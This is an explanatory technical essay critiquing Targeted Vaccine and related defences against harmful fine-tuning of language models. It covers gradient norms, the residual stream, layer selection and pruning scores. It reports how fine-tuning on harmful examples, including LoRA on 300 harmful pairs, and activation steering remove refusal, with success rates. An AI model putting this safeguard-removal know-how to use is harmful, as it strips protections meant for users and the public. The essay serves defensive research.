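# Gradient norms on harmful data and the layers that matter for safety in language models

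## Harmful fine-tuning, layers and gradients

Companies usually train their language models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. A model that refuses to write malware may agree after brief training on examples of compliance, which researchers call harmful fine-tuning. Researchers have proposed many defences, some of which protect only part of the model. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), for example, chooses which layers to protect by the size of the gradient that harmful examples produce there. This choice rests on two claims: that the last layers of a model show small gradients on harmful data, and that those layers therefore contribute little to safety. Nearly all the evidence on both claims comes from open models with about 2 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it may not carry over to larger ones.

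### Layers and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are Transformers. A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, which much of this research uses, has 32 layers.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the feed-forward network then transforms the vector of each token separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they received. If hₗ is the vector that enters layer l, aₗ the output of attention and mₗ the output of the feed-forward network, then

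hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

The vector h is the hidden embedding, also called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

Applying the equation at every layer gives a final vector equal to the original token embedding plus the sum of what the layers added. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes out this form for the standard design. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They point out that information a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. So a layer can affect the output directly, because its addition is part of the final sum, and indirectly, because later layers compute with what it added.

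How much a layer contributes depends on how contribution is measured. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran ten maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B and compared the length of the vector each layer adds with the length of the vector already in the residual stream. This ratio dropped sharply near the middle of the model and recovered only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half also had little effect on the computations of the layers after it. Yet the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the token being predicted at that moment. The experiment did not study safety, and the model is larger than those in the safety studies, but the results are a reason to distrust the phrase "contributes little" when no measure is given.

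### How fine-tuning removes refusal

Safety training comes after a model has learned to predict text in general. The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects an alignment dataset of harmful prompts paired with safe answers and adjusts the model's parameters until it gives those answers a high probability. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer.

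A fine-tuning service lets customers train the finished model on their own data. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the usual setting, in which the customer controls the data and the provider controls the training procedure and runs the resulting model on its own servers. Some of the customer's examples pair a harmful prompt with a compliant answer, either because the customer wants to undo the model's safety training or because nobody filtered the data. The provider could repeat the safety training after every job. According to the survey, providers usually don't, because alignment datasets are large and training on them again is expensive, and because a second round of safety training may damage the skill the customer wanted.

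Researchers measure the loss of refusal with a harmful score, the percentage of a model's answers to unseen malicious prompts that a separate moderation model labels unsafe. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, most of them school maths problems, and then tested it on 699 malicious prompts. The harmful score was 2.05% with no harmful examples, 10.68% when 5% of the examples were harmful, and 27.85% when 25% were. Accuracy on the maths problems fell only from 12.23% to 10.53%, so a provider that checked only the customer's task would see little wrong. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) makes the same point about fine-tuning services in general.

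Harmful scores from different papers are not comparable. For Llama-2-7B with no defence beyond ordinary safety training, fine-tuned with 1,000 examples from a film-review classification task and 20% harmful data, the harmful score is 36.29% in *Antibody*, 61.70% in *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) and 71.89% in *Targeted Vaccine*. The three teams used different training settings, which apparently was enough to nearly double the score. Comparisons between methods within one paper are more reliable.

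In the *Booster* experiments, Huang and colleagues also trained an aligned Llama-2-7B on purely harmful data and, separately, on purely film reviews. The harmful score rose during training on the harmful data and hardly changed during training on the reviews. The model trained on harmful data also became more likely to produce harmful answers that were absent from that data, which means it had learned something more general than the examples. The survey describes a second symptom, hidden embedding drift. Fine-tuning shifted the hidden embeddings of the same alignment data, and the shift grew with the share of harmful data. To counter this drift, Vaccine, the predecessor of Targeted Vaccine, adds small deliberate shifts, or perturbations, to the hidden embeddings during safety training so that refusal survives similar shifts later.

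Most of these experiments don't retrain the whole model. They use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and train a small correction beside it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

The matrix A has only r rows, B has only r columns, and α is a scaling constant. For a square matrix 4,096 wide and r = 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4% as many as the 16.8 million in the original matrix.

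That small correction is enough to remove refusal from more recent models too. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on 300 harmful pairs. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of a set of harmful coding requests. This is a harsher test than the mixtures above because all 300 examples were harmful. In the Qwen model, 300 general harmful examples did more damage on three harmful-code benchmarks than either of two sets of 300 code-related ones.

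### Gradients and their norms

Training reduces a number called the loss. For text, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target token. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises when each parameter increases slightly, and each training step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. The norm of a gradient is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It measures how steeply the loss changes, but not in which direction. For example, a gradient of (3, −4) has norm 5.

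A gradient on harmful data is computed with the harmful answer as the target. Suppose the target answer to a harmful prompt begins with "Sure", and a safety-trained model gives that word a probability of 0.01. The loss on that word is −ln 0.01, about 4.6. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) gives the gradient on the target token's score (the raw number that the model turns into a probability) as the probability minus one, here −0.99. If harmful fine-tuning raises the probability to 0.99, this gradient shrinks to −0.01. The same prompt and answer therefore produce a large gradient in a model that refuses and almost none in one that complies.

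Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, starts from this value at the output and works back through the layers. It produces two quantities for each layer, and people loosely call either one "the layer's gradient".

The gradient on the hidden embedding, ∂L/∂hₗ, is the change in the loss L when the vector at layer l shifts slightly and every weight stays the same. Targeted Vaccine ranks layers by the norm of this one. The gradient on the weights, ∂L/∂W, is the change in the loss when the layer's own parameters shift. For a matrix W that turns an input x into an output z = xW, Katz and colleagues write the weight gradient for a single token as

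∂L/∂W = xᵀδ, with δ = ∂L/∂z

The norm of this product is the length of x times the length of δ. If δ has length 3, the norm is 6 for an input of length 2 and 30 for an input of length 10. The weight gradient for a whole sequence is the sum of these products over its tokens, and they can partly cancel. A ranking of layers by weight gradients can therefore differ from a ranking by hidden-embedding gradients, even for the same model and data.

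Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the gradient at the output travels directly back along it, as Katz and colleagues note, and each layer on the way back adds a further term. The gradient on the hidden embedding at layer l therefore depends on everything computed after that point, so its norm gives only limited information about the weights of layer l itself.

### Why defenders select layers

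Defences require extra time and memory. Booster simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning during safety training, which takes three gradient computations per step instead of the usual one. In tests by Huang and colleagues, safety training took 1.86 hours with Booster and 0.54 hours without, and memory use rose from 49.33 to 57.86 gigabytes. The provider does this training only once, before serving any customers, but the extra computing requirements still limit who can use the defence.

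Vaccine must keep every layer's activations (the intermediate results of the computation) and gradients in memory to compute its perturbations. A frozen layer, whose weights stay fixed during training, doesn't need this storage. Liu and colleagues train and perturb only a few layers at each step, which cuts peak memory use from 34.25 to 23.45 gigabytes, little enough to fit on a consumer graphics card.

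A defence that perturbs or constrains a layer also risks harming the model's ordinary abilities, which depend on that layer too, so a defender would rather leave alone the layers that have nothing to do with safety. Liu and colleagues argue that perturbing such layers also weakens the defence itself. Avoiding them assumes that the defender can tell which layers they are.

### Four meanings of "matters for safety"

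Four different experiments could support the statement that a layer matters for safety, and each gives the statement a different meaning.

| Meaning | What the experimenter does | The layer matters if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer | Copies the layer's weights into a model without safety training | the receiving model starts to refuse |
| Intervention | Removes, scales or otherwise alters the layer | the model refuses more or less often |
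| Readability | Trains a simple classifier on the hidden embeddings at that layer | the classifier separates harmful from harmless requests |
| Protection | Freezes, perturbs or constrains the layer as a defence | later harmful fine-tuning does less damage |

A toy model with 32 layers shows how these can differ. Layer 10 detects harmful requests and sets one coordinate of the hidden embedding, the flag, to 1; otherwise the flag stays at 0. Layer 20 adds four times the flag to a second coordinate, the refusal score, which starts at −1. No other layer reads or changes either coordinate, and the model refuses if the final score is above zero. The score ends at 3 for a harmful request, which the model refuses, and at −1 for a harmless one, which it answers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes theoretical constructions of this kind, in which each layer fills in empty coordinates that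 all later layers can access.

Layer 30 matters only in the sense that a classifier can read the flag there with perfect accuracy, since deleting the layer changes no answer. If layer 20 is deleted, the refusal score stays at −1 and the model answers everything. Copying layer 20 alone into a model that has no detector does not make that model refuse, because nothing in it sets the flag. Protecting layer 20 may not preserve refusal either. A fine-tuning run that cannot change layers 10 and 20 can still train layer 25 to subtract 5 from the refusal score, which brings the score for a harmful request to −2. The model then complies, even though the flag is still 1. Freezing layer 25, which had no part in refusal before the attack, would have blocked that run, at least until training made the same change in another layer.

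Tian and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's hidden embeddings of 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. They did this for three models, before and after harmful fine-tuning, and scored each probe by its AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. After fine-tuning, all three models complied with nearly every harmful request, yet the AUC in their late layers stayed above 0.97. Because the team trained fresh probes on each version of each model, the result shows that the information separating harmful from harmless requests is still present, but not that the original refusal mechanism survived.

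In the same paper, shifting the hidden embeddings at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer model, away from refusal raised compliance on 30 harmful requests from about 10% to 63%. The shift acts on the running sum, to which all the earlier layers have contributed, so it would work equally well if the weights of layer 27 played no part in refusal. The result therefore doesn't show that layer 27 itself matters for refusal. In the toy model, subtracting 5 from the refusal score just after layer 30 also ends every refusal, even though layer 30 does nothing.

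## The origin of the claim: the Targeted Vaccine experiments

The claim that harmful gradients reveal which layers matter for safety comes from Liu and colleagues, who released *Targeted Vaccine* as a preprint in October 2024. They published a later version, with one more author, in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025. The preprint's argument rests on two experiments with Llama-2-7B. In one, the team applied an existing defence, Vaccine, to only part of the model. In the other, they measured the harmful gradient norm at every layer.

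### How Vaccine perturbs a model

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) conjectured that drift in the hidden embeddings breaks refusal. They therefore shifted the embeddings during safety training in the most damaging direction they could find, and trained the model to give safe answers anyway.

Let ε stand for the shifts at all layers together, and L(w, ε) for the loss on the alignment dataset when the model has weights w and those shifts. Vaccine looks for the weights that minimise the worst case:

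M(w) = max L(w, ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

The number ρ limits the total length of the shifts. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so Huang and colleagues treat the loss as linear in the shifts:

L(w, ε) ≈ L(w, 0) + Σ εₗ·gₗ

Here gₗ is the gradient of the alignment loss on the hidden embedding at layer l. Under this approximation, the most damaging shift at each layer is

εₗ = ρ·gₗ/‖g‖, with ‖g‖ = √(Σ‖gₗ‖²)

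Every training step therefore needs two passes through the model. The first pass measures the gradients gₗ. In the second, the published code for *Vaccine* attaches a small function to each layer that adds the shift to the layer's output. The optimiser then updates the weights using the gradient from this second pass. On Llama-2-7B, a step took 0.73 seconds instead of 0.37.

Huang and colleagues use "hidden embedding" to mean the output of a layer's attention module, which is slightly different from the vector the whole layer passes on. The layer adds the attention output to the residual stream, so a shift in that output shifts the stream equally at that point, and the difference doesn't affect the argument here.

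All layers share a single budget, ρ. Suppose a four-layer model has alignment gradients of length 4, 3, 2 and 1, and ρ is 2. Then ‖g‖ is √30, about 5.48, and the four shifts have lengths 1.46, 1.10, 0.73 and 0.37. In the linear approximation, a layer's contribution to the rise in loss is proportional to the square of its gradient norm, so the last layer accounts for one thirtieth of the rise. The combined shift always has norm ρ, even late in training when the gradients are tiny, so the size of each layer's shift depends on how large its gradient is relative to the others.

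Vaccine had a moderate effect in its original tests. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest came from a film-review classification task. After fine-tuning, the harmful score was 55.20% with ordinary safety training and 48.20% with Vaccine, while accuracy on the reviews was 94.40% and 93.80% respectively. A larger ρ gave more protection but lowered accuracy. As ρ rose from 0.01 to 10, the harmful score fell from 54.40% to 44.20% and accuracy fell from 94.40% to 89.00%.

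The direction of the shifts matters too. Gradient-based shifts with ρ = 2 gave a harmful score of 49.00% and an accuracy of 93.60%. When the team replaced them with random noise of moderate strength, the harmful score was 56.00% and accuracy dropped to 73.80%. Much stronger noise lowered the harmful score to 16.60%, but that model classified only 46.60% of the reviews correctly, which is worse than guessing between two labels.

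### Two observations on Llama-2-7B

Liu and colleagues tested whether Vaccine needs to perturb every layer. They perturbed the first few layers of Llama-2-7B, counting from the input, then progressively more, and measured the harmful score after an attack each time. The score was lowest, at 14.60%, when they perturbed about 20 layers, and was 23.75% when they perturbed all 32, as ordinary Vaccine does. They concluded that perturbing roughly the last ten layers makes the defence worse.

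A defender can't find the best set of layers by trial and error, since 32 layers have more than four billion possible subsets. Liu and colleagues therefore wanted a measurement that could identify the best layers with little compute. They conjectured that the gradient norm on harmful data would work, citing research on sparse training (training a network with most of its connections removed) in which gradient norms indicate which parameters are important. When they measured the norm at each layer of Llama-2-7B on a harmful dataset, the last 10 layers had clearly smaller norms than the first 20. Perturbing the last layers had also weakened the defence, so they inferred that a small harmful gradient norm identifies "safety-irrelevant" layers.

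When it presents the two results, *Targeted Vaccine* says only that they seem to indicate this. Its abstract drops the hedge and presents the gradient norm as the metric that identifies the safety-critical layers. Later publications repeat the stronger wording. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as using harmful gradient norms to identify critical layers, and *Surgery* (2026), another defence paper, lists the norm among existing measures of how critical each layer is. Yet Huang and colleagues, whose survey of harmful fine-tuning shares an author with *Targeted Vaccine*, write that the field still needs a layer-by-layer analysis of whether some layers matter more for safety in all models.

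"Safety-irrelevant" is also a confusing name for what the first experiment measured. Liu and colleagues use it for layers where a perturbation may make the defence worse, and "better left unperturbed" would describe those layers more accurately. The researchers didn't delete the last layers, scale them or copy them into another model, so the experiment can't show whether those layers take part in refusal. And if perturbing a group of layers really raises the harmful score by nine points, those layers considerably affect whether the model's refusals survive an attack.

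### How Targeted Vaccine draws its layers

The method uses the harmful dataset only to decide how often to train each layer. The alignment dataset supplies the training examples and, as in Vaccine, determines the shifts. For Llama-2-7B the procedure is as follows:

1. Every 200 training steps, compute the loss on harmful data and record sₗ, the norm of its gradient on the hidden embedding at each layer.
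2. Turn the norms into probabilities by dividing each one by their sum, pₗ = sₗ/Σs.
3. At every step, draw 8 of the 32 layers at random with these probabilities and freeze the other 24.
4. Run a first pass on a batch of alignment data and compute the shifts for the 8 drawn layers, with Vaccine's formula applied to those layers alone.
5. Run a second pass with the shifts added, and update the weights of the 8 layers.

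Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 alignment examples in batches of 10 for 20 rounds, or 4,000 steps. They therefore recomputed the probabilities 20 times, and each layer took part in about 1,000 steps on average.

The weighting is gentler than the phrase "selecting safety-critical layers" suggests. Take a model with four layers whose harmful gradient norms are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and draw two different layers at each step. The probabilities for the first draw are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The last layer can come up first, with probability 0.1, or second, after one of the others:

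0.1 + 0.4·(0.1/0.6) + 0.3·(0.1/0.7) + 0.2·(0.1/0.8) ≈ 0.235

Targeted Vaccine trains and perturbs the last layer in about 23% of steps, compared with 50% if it drew all four layers equally often. It trains and perturbs the first layer in about 72% of steps. The first layer's norm is four times as large as the last layer's, but the algorithm trains it only about three times as often. The algorithm never excludes a layer completely, and a layer with a small norm still gets a good deal of perturbed training over 4,000 steps.

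### Results

The main comparison uses Llama-2-7B with 1,000 fine-tuning examples from the film-review task and a varying share of harmful data. The table gives the harmful scores that Liu and colleagues report, in percent.

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Targeted Vaccine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 14.37 | 9.18 | 4.39 |
| 10% | 30.94 | 23.75 | 14.97 |
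| 20% | 71.89 | 45.71 | 30.34 |
| 40% | 79.24 | 59.88 | 48.30 |

Targeted Vaccine has the lowest score in every row, and its accuracy on the reviews is about the same as Vaccine's. At 10% harmful data it also did better than two defences that train on harmful examples directly, TAR (19.16%) and RepNoise (26.55%). The gap between Vaccine and Targeted Vaccine was wider for other customer tasks. With news classification, the score was 27.54% for Vaccine and 9.58% for Targeted Vaccine, and with school maths problems it was 34.33% for Vaccine and 17.96% for Targeted Vaccine.

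Across models the picture is less even. These are the harmful scores with 10% harmful data:

| Model | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Targeted Vaccine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 68.26 | 34.13 | 25.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.94 | 23.75 | 14.97 |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.58 | 4.59 | 4.02 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.59 | 2.70 | 2.40 |

Targeted Vaccine shows a clear advantage over Vaccine only on Gemma and Llama, and on Gemma it lost two points in accuracy. If the test used about 500 prompts, as the original Vaccine tests did, the difference is three answers on Vicuna and one or two on Qwen. The attack barely affected Qwen even after ordinary safety training, so the results on that model can't show which defence is better.

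Targeted Vaccine saves memory mainly by freezing layers, rather than by perturbing fewer of them. On Llama-2-7B, ordinary safety training, which perturbs no layers, needed only half a gigabyte less memory than Vaccine. Any other method that froze 24 of the 32 layers at each step would probably save a similar amount, whichever layers it froze.

### How much the scores vary by chance

Liu and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, but they varied four settings of Targeted Vaccine one at a time on Llama-2-7B. These tests give a rough idea of how noisy the harmful scores are. Each row lists the scores in the same order as the settings.

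| What varies | Settings | Harmful score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers drawn per step | 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 17 | 20.36, 14.97, 14.17, 15.77, 14.37, 14.17 |
| Size of the harmful dataset | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 600 | 13.97, 14.97, 18.76, 15.17, 15.77, 16.37 |
| Steps between recalculations | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 600 | 16.97, 14.97, 16.97, 16.17, 14.57, 15.57 |
| Perturbation strength ρ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 14.77, 16.17, 14.97, 19.76, 10.56, 16.57 |

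The score falls from 19.76% at ρ = 4 to 10.56% at ρ = 5, then rises to 16.57% at ρ = 6. No plausible mechanism would make a strength of 5 so much better than both 4 and 6, so most of this variation is probably chance. The drop from 4 to 5 is 9.20 points, slightly more than the 9.15-point difference between perturbing 20 layers and perturbing 32 in the first experiment.

A score of about 15% on 500 test prompts has a margin of error of roughly three points from the choice of prompts alone, not counting variation in training. In the original Vaccine experiments, Huang and colleagues give 55.20%, 55.70% and 59.20% in different places for what appears to be the same test of ordinary safety training. *TamperBench* (2026), a suite of tests for defences of this kind, reports 7% for its own version of Targeted Vaccine at the same 10% share of harmful data, about half the original figure.

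Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole advantage over Vaccine. The table contains 21 different configurations, counting the repeated default once, and all of them score below Vaccine's 23.75%, with an average of about 15.8%. The evidence for Vaccine's score is weaker, because it apparently comes from a single round of safety training with a single ρ. The results for other harmful shares and customer tasks don't settle this, because a provider aligns the model once and then fine-tunes copies of it, so those tests probably reuse the same aligned model. If that model happened to be poor, Vaccine would look bad in all of them.

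Liu and colleagues also tuned ρ for their own method but didn't retune it for Vaccine. They chose ρ = 3 for Targeted Vaccine after comparing six values, mainly because accuracy was highest there. For Vaccine they kept ρ = 2, which they describe as the best value in the original tests, although those tests found lower harmful scores at ρ = 5 and ρ = 10, with lower accuracy. This probably matters little, since Targeted Vaccine scored 16.17% with ρ = 2, but a retuned Vaccine might have closed part of the gap.

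The second row of the table bears more directly on the gradient norm. If the norms direct training to the right layers, more harmful examples should improve the estimate of the norms and therefore the defence. The scores show no such improvement. The lowest score in the row came from 100 examples and the highest from 300. Liu and colleagues suggest that the estimate of layer importance becomes less accurate as the dataset grows, although a larger sample would normally make it more accurate. A simpler explanation is that the defence isn't very sensitive to the norms and the differences are noise. It's also possible that all six datasets gave nearly the same probabilities, in which case the test can't show whether the norms are useful.

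### Does the first experiment support the inference?

The claim that the last layers are irrelevant to safety depends on the nine-point difference between perturbing about 20 layers and perturbing all 32. Liu and colleagues always added layers in order from the first, so the effect of which layers they perturbed can't be separated from the effect of how many. Perturbing 20 layers may be better than perturbing 32, wherever the 20 are. Perturbing the last 20 layers, or 20 spread evenly through the model, would have distinguished the two explanations.

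Vaccine may also perturb the last layers only weakly, because the shift at each layer is proportional to that layer's gradient on the alignment data. If these gradients have a profile like the harmful ones, and each of the last 12 layers has a quarter of the norm of each of the first 20, including the last 12 shortens the shifts at the other layers by less than 2%. In the linear approximation, the last 12 together account for less than 4% of the rise in loss. Perturbing all 32 layers would then be almost the same as perturbing only the first 20. Such a small change seems unlikely to make the result nine points worse, though with ρ = 2 the shifts may be too large for the linear approximation to be accurate.

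Liu and colleagues could answer that the two profiles differ. If the last layers had small gradients on harmful data but large ones on alignment data, Vaccine would perturb them strongly, and their explanation would make sense. The preprint shows only the harmful profile, so readers can't check this. Even then, the defence might suffer because the early layers are shifted less, rather than because the late layers are shifted too. The total size of the perturbation is fixed by ρ, so if all 32 layers had equal alignment gradients, extending the perturbation from 20 layers to 32 would shorten the shift at each of the first 20 by 21%. Raising ρ from 2 to about 2.5 for the 32-layer version would restore the early shifts and test this explanation.

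The higher harmful score could also come from training more layers rather than from perturbing them. Targeted Vaccine freezes the layers it doesn't perturb, but Liu and colleagues don't specify whether this was true of the first experiment. If it was, going from 20 perturbed layers to 32 also meant training 12 more layers.

The difference could also be largely noise. The 14.60% figure is the lowest point on a curve, and repeating the lowest of several noisy measurements usually gives a higher value.

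### What sampling by gradient norm adds

The second argument for the norm, that a method based on it works, is weak because Targeted Vaccine's score of 14.97% is no better than the 14.60% from perturbing about the first 20 layers. With 32 layers perturbed, that experiment gives Vaccine's reported score, so it apparently used a perturbation strength of ρ = 2, at which Targeted Vaccine scored 16.17%. These differences are too small to rank the two approaches. Sampling layers saves memory, but it would do so even if the algorithm ignored the gradients.

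Targeted Vaccine differs from Vaccine in several ways. It is more likely to select layers with large gradients on harmful data, it trains each layer in only some of the steps, and it applies its whole perturbation to 8 layers. If gradients were equal in size across layers, Vaccine's ρ = 2 would shift each of the 32 layers by 2/√32, about 0.35. Targeted Vaccine's ρ = 3 would shift each of the 8 selected layers by 3/√8, about 1.06, which is three times as far.

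The stronger shifts probably don't explain the difference. With ρ = 1, Targeted Vaccine shifts each drawn layer by 1/√8, or about 0.35, the same as Vaccine, and its harmful score was still only 14.77%. The two main remaining explanations are the choice of layers and the fact that each layer trains only part of the time.

A control that draws 8 layers with equal probability would show whether the gradient norms matter. The preprint doesn't include one, although it would have been easy to run. Liu and colleagues cite earlier methods that train a random subset of layers at each step, to save memory rather than for safety. If equal sampling also brought the harmful score down to about 15%, the gradient norms would contribute nothing. If it gave a score close to Vaccine's 23.75%, the case for the norms would be much stronger. Sampling that favoured the layers with the smallest norms would be an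 even harder test.

The results for different numbers of layers don't favour the claim. If each of the last ten layers has half the norm of each of the other 22, a late layer takes part in roughly 16% of steps when the algorithm draws 8 layers and roughly 37% when it draws 17. If perturbing late layers were as damaging as the first experiment suggests, the harmful score should rise, but it was 14.97% with 8 layers and 14.17% with 17. This is weak evidence because the early layers also train more often when the algorithm draws 17 layers, which could hide some damage.

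### The data behind the gradient profile

The preprint shows the gradient profile for one model and one harmful dataset. Liu and colleagues don't say when during training they measured it, although the loss on a harmful answer changes a great deal as a model learns to refuse, and the gradient changes with it.

The Targeted Vaccine experiments also don't include a gradient-norm profile for harmless text. Gradients on ordinary questions and answers may well be smaller in the last layers too. If so, the profile for harmful data would reflect how the network passes gradients back through its layers, not anything specific to safety. Measuring the norms on a few hundred harmless examples would settle this for Llama-2-7B and take little compute.

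The harmful examples used to choose layers and those used in the attack both come from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and answers with safety labels. Liu and colleagues took the 200 harmful examples for layer selection and the 2,000 alignment examples from an enriched version of BeaverTails, and the harmful part of the fine-tuning data from BeaverTails itself. The researchers who built BeaverTails also made the moderation model that labelled the answers. Vaccine uses no harmful answers during safety training, so Targeted Vaccine had information about the kind of data in the attack that Vaccine lacked. An attacker could use other data, such as malware requests or examples in another language, but the preprint includes no second harmful dataset, either for choosing the layers or for attacking the model.

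## What a gradient norm can say about a layer's importance

Liu and colleagues cite a sparse-training paper in support of the gradient norm, but that paper and basic calculus both support a narrower claim than theirs. A gradient norm measures how quickly a small change to a layer can raise or lower the loss. It doesn't measure how much worse the model would be without that layer, and in a deep network it also depends on how far the layer is from the output.

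### Small steps and deletions

Let g be the gradient of the loss L at the current weights w. If the weights move by a small step δ, then

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ

Among all steps of small length η, the one directly opposite to the gradient g lowers the loss most, by about η‖g‖. So the norm is the fastest rate at which a small step can change the loss. Deleting a component instead sets its weights w to zero, a step of δ = −w that usually isn't small and rarely points along the gradient.

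Ranking weights by gradient size can give the opposite order from ranking them by how much deleting them changes the loss. For example, a model with a single weight w and the loss L(w) = (w − 1)² has the gradient 2(w − 1). At w = 1 the gradient is 0, but deleting the weight (setting it to 0) raises the loss from 0 to 1. At w = 0 the gradient is −2, but deleting the weight changes nothing because it is already 0.

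### What the cited paper does with gradients

The claim comes from *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019), which introduced RigL, a method for training networks in which most connections are missing. RigL starts with a random sparse network and rewires it at regular intervals, usually every 100 steps. Each time, it removes the active connections with the smallest weights in each layer and activates an equal number of inactive connections in the same layer, choosing those with the largest gradients. Sundar and Dwaraknath's (2021) reproducibility report describes the rule in the same way, with the gradient comparison restricted to inactive weights.

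A newly activated connection starts with a weight of zero, the w = 0 case above, so at first it has no effect on the output. Evci and colleagues want to activate the connections that would reduce the loss fastest once training can change them, and the gradient is a sensible guide to which ones those are. To decide which existing connections to keep, they use the size of the weights, not the gradients.

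RigL doesn't rank layers either. Evci and colleagues fix the share of connections in each layer before training and avoid moving parameters between layers, since that would make it hard to control how much computation the final network needs. They mention another method, Sparse Networks from Scratch, that lets the shares change and chooses new connections by momentum, a running average of past gradients. That method would have been a closer precedent for Targeted Vaccine, although it too uses gradients to decide what to add.

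The RigL results are good evidence that gradients help to choose which missing connections to train. With 80% of the connections missing from ResNet-50, an image classifier, RigL reached 74.6% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, compared with 72.9% for a method that adds connections at random. With 90% missing, the figures were 72.0% and 69.6%. However, these results are not evidence that an existing layer with small gradients is unimportant.

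### Other ways to score importance

Researchers who want to estimate the effect of a deletion usually bring the weight into the calculation. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, attach a switch cⱼ to every weight, so that the network uses cⱼwⱼ in place of wⱼ. The switch is 1 for a connection that stays and 0 for one that goes. Testing each switch separately would take millions of runs, so they use the derivative of the loss with respect to the switch, which a single pass forward and back gives for every weight at once. By the chain rule, this derivative is

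∂L/∂cⱼ = wⱼ · ∂L/∂wⱼ

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes the SNIP score as the absolute value of a weight times its gradient. Lee and colleagues then divide this by the sum of the scores over all weights. They warn against confusing the score with the ordinary weight gradient, which measures the effect of changing a weight by a fixed amount, while the SNIP score measures the effect of changing it by a fixed percentage.

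For the one-weight loss, the rise from deletion has an exact formula:

L(0) − L(w) = −gw + ½Hw²

Here H is the second derivative, which equals 2. SNIP uses the size of the first term, while some older pruning methods, which Lee and colleagues also describe, use the second term. The table compares these scores with the true effect of deletion at three values of w.

| Quantity | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0 |
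| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the gradient | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient divided by weight | 0 | 2 | undefined |
| Weight times gradient (SNIP) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ½Hw² | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Actual rise in loss after deletion | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

SNIP fails at w = 1 because the loss is at its minimum there and has no slope. Lee and colleagues apply the score before training, when the network is far from a minimum, which largely avoids this problem. A safety-trained model is also far from a minimum of the loss on harmful answers, so SNIP is a more reasonable first estimate for such a model than one would expect from the toy example.

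The second row of the table is the relative gradient norm, which for a whole layer is ‖G‖/‖W‖, where G is the gradient on the weight matrix W. In plain gradient descent, each step changes the weights by −ηG, where η is now the learning rate, so the relative norm times η is the fraction by which one step changes the layer. The relative norm helps predict which layers will change fastest, but it has no direct connection to what the model would lose if the layer were removed.

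Both the plain and the relative norm also depend on how the programmer writes the model. Suppose a weight of 4 has a gradient of 1, and someone rewrites the weight as 2u, with u = 2. The model computes the same thing, but the gradient doubles to 2 and the relative gradient rises from 0.25 to 1, while weight times gradient is still 4. LoRA contains a similar factor, α/r, so the gradient norms of its adapters depend partly on a setting that has nothing to do with safety.

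Fisher information is another common score. For a single parameter, it is the average squared gradient of an answer's log-probability, taken over answers sampled from the model. It measures how strongly a small change in the parameter alters the model's likely answers, regardless of which answers a dataset contains.

On harmful data, the squared gradient and the Fisher information differ greatly. In the earlier example of a refusing model that gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01, the squared gradient on that word's score is about 0.98, but the Fisher information is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0099. If harmful fine-tuning raises the probability to 0.99, the squared gradient drops to 0.0001 and the Fisher information is still 0.0099. Many implementations save time by using the dataset's answers instead of the model's own, so their scores behave much more like the squared harmful gradient. They still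 differ from the square of the average gradient, because they square each example's gradient before averaging. For example, gradients of 3 and −3 average to 0, but their squares average to 9.

### A first estimate for removing a whole layer

SNIP's switch also works for an entire layer. Let uₗ be everything that layer l adds to the residual stream, its attention output plus its feed-forward output, and multiply it by a switch c:

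hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + c·uₗ

At c = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to c is gₗ₊₁·uₗ, where gₗ₊₁ is the gradient on the hidden embedding just after the layer and uₗ is what the layer adds. The estimated effect of removing the layer therefore depends on the lengths of gₗ₊₁ and uₗ and the angle between them. The harmful gradient norm gives only the length of gₗ₊₁.

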